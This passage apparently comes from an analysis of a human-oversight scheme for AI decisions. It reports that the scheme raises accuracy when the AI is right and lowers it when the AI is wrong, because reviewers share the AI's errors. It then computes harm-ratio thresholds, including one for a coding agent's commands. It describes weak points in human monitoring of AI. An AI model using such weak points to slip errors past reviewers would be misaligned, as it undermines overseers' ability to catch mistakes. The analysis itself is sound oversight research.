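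However, the scheme has a serious weakness as a form of oversight. It raised accuracy by 10.4 points when the AI was right but lowered it by 11.9 points when the AI was wrong, because people tended to get the same cases wrong as the AI. The AI was right 77 percent of the time, so in 100 cases the scheme would add about 8.0 correct decisions where the AI was right and lose about 2.7 where it was wrong. The scheme is worth using unless accepting a wrong answer from the AI does at least three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

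That threshold depends on how often the AI errs. If 99 percent of a coding agent's commands are harmless and the same gains and losses apply, the scheme is a mistake only if accepting a bad command does more than about 87 times as much harm as refusing a good one. Some bad commands easily exceed that ratio, since a needless refusal may delay the user by only a few seconds.
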